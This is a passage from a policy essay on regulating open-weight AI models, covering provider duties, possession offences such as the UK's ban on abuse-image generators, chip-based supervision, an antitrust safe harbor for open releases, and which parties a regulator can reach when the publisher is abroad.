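These duties place little burden on harmless models, because they apply only when someone offers a service and can vary with the service's risk. The provider of a medical chatbot, for example, could face stricter duties than the provider of a tool for summarising meetings. The duties work well against defective products and careless companies, but they fail against a person who downloads a model to commit a crime, because that person isn't offering a service.

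### What a ban would have to cover

In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers asked in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. The effect of a ban would depend on which act it prohibits. A ban on publishing would affect developers and, in the United States, would face First Amendment challenges. A ban on commercial use would affect businesses, but Amodei objects that it would do nothing about misuse because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Covering private copies would require a ban on possession.

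The United Kingdom has passed such a law for one kind of tool. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received royal assent on April 29. Section 72, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool for creating child sexual abuse images. The offence applies to companies as well as individuals, according to Osborne Clarke, and carries up to five years in prison. As of August 25, 2026, the official text still marked the section "Prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

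The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do. A general image generator is presumably not illegal just because a user could misuse it, but a copy fine-tuned to produce abuse images is. The law therefore places very little burden on harmless models. It could have prevented researchers from testing illegal tools, so ministers can permit organisations to possess them for purposes such as testing.

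Police still have to find the file, perhaps on a computer they seized for another reason, and they will miss many copies. But the law can punish people who keep or trade these tools before anyone proves that they made a particular image.

This approach would be difficult to extend to hacking. A hospital's security team may want the same vulnerability-finding model as an attacker, whereas nobody has a legitimate everyday use for a generator of abuse images. It would be easier to justify an offence of possessing a model that someone had deliberately adapted to help make biological weapons. But prosecutors would have to prove the purpose of the changes, which could be hard if the same training also had a use in medicine.

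### Whether restriction moves misuse out of sight

Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative may push people toward less supervised options, such as informal copies or providers outside Western rules. This could especially harm poorer countries. Gomes cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and just 30 of those have the chips needed for AI. Organisations elsewhere can adapt a small open model to run on ordinary servers, but without one they may have to send their data abroad.

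The evidence that restrictions shift use elsewhere is indirect. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These cases make such a shift plausible, but they concern chips and workplace rules rather than government restrictions on open models.

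Banning companies from hosting an open-weight model could increase misuse if people switch to private copies. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a hosted model and the hosts stop 40 of them, so 60 succeed. If the government bans hosting and 50 of the 100 give up while the rest succeed with private copies, successful misuse falls to 50. If only 30 give up, it rises to 70. The ban reduces misuse only if it discourages more people than the hosts would have stopped, so it is most likely to increase misuse when hosts monitor well and private copies are easy to run.

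Gomes's preferred alternative is to build supervision into the chips. A secure processor could record large training runs and check in periodically with a licensing authority, and the most capable models would run only on approved machines. Existing chips would lack these features for years, and Gomes acknowledges that the main obstacle is getting chipmakers to adopt them. Limiting the most capable models to approved machines would also prevent unauthorised copying, but it would end open release of those models as people now understand it, even though the proposal is meant to preserve openness.

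Others emphasise the drawbacks of broad restrictions. One article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would leave the world to adopt Chinese models. Another Just Security article objects that export controls on open models would force developers to identify everyone who downloads them, which would destroy the core of open access. It prefers a model-by-model approach. Stout wants to preserve a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. These are strong arguments against restricting all open weights but much weaker ones against testing the few most capable models, and deciding model by model would itself require some kind of test.

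### A safe harbor in return for openness

The leading American developers want Congress to let them cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, without breaking antitrust law. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes granting this protection on the condition that any developer using it publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

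The safe harbor would protect developers from antitrust claims over their cooperation, but not from liability for harm their open models cause. It would place no burden on developers that did not ask for it. The proposal could also give evaluators better evidence than they have for most open releases. The leading developers do not openly release even their older models. If they met the schedule by releasing models they had already hosted for a year, evaluators could use what the developers had learned from hosting them.

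A fixed release schedule could put pressure on evaluators. If a developer would lose valuable legal protection by missing a release, both it and a friendly government would want the model to pass its evaluation. Congress would have to let a failed evaluation delay a release without penalty. It would then need to stop developers from failing their own models on purpose to keep them closed, so someone other than the developer should choose the tests.

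### When the publisher is abroad

Suppose Larkfield uploads its model from its own country to an international platform. The regulator in another country, Norland, believes the model is dangerous, but Larkfield has no office, staff or assets there.

| Proposal | Whom Norland could reach | What it could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework or staged release | Nobody, unless Larkfield cooperates | The decision to publish |
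| Equal testing | Larkfield, if it wants customers in Norland | An upload by a company that does not |
| Platform duties | Platforms with business in Norland, and internet providers that can block others | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Cloud duties | Data centres in Norland and foreign cloud companies that do business there | Home computers and other foreign clouds |
| Duties on businesses | Companies in Norland that serve the model | Private users |
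| Possession offence | People in Norland | Attackers abroad |
| Antitrust safe harbor | Developers that need protection from Norland's antitrust law | Larkfield |

Norland can therefore regulate several parties, even though it cannot reach Larkfield. Rules on those parties can protect its residents from a badly designed chatbot or make abuse images harder to produce there. But an attacker in a third country could run the model on a private computer and use it to hack Norland's hospitals without involving any company or person in the table.

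Only Larkfield's home government could have stopped the upload. For Kimi K3, the developer's home government was China's. MacCarthy thinks the United States should use access to its market to encourage Chinese cooperation, and that exempting open models from review gives up this leverage. The threat of losing access would matter to Moonshot, which sells access to its models, but not to a publisher that wants no American customers. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

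If Larkfield's government refuses to act, Norland can still download the model and test it. Norland's testers could remove the safeguards, use the model to look for the flaws an attacker would find in hospital software, and tell the hospitals which to fix first.
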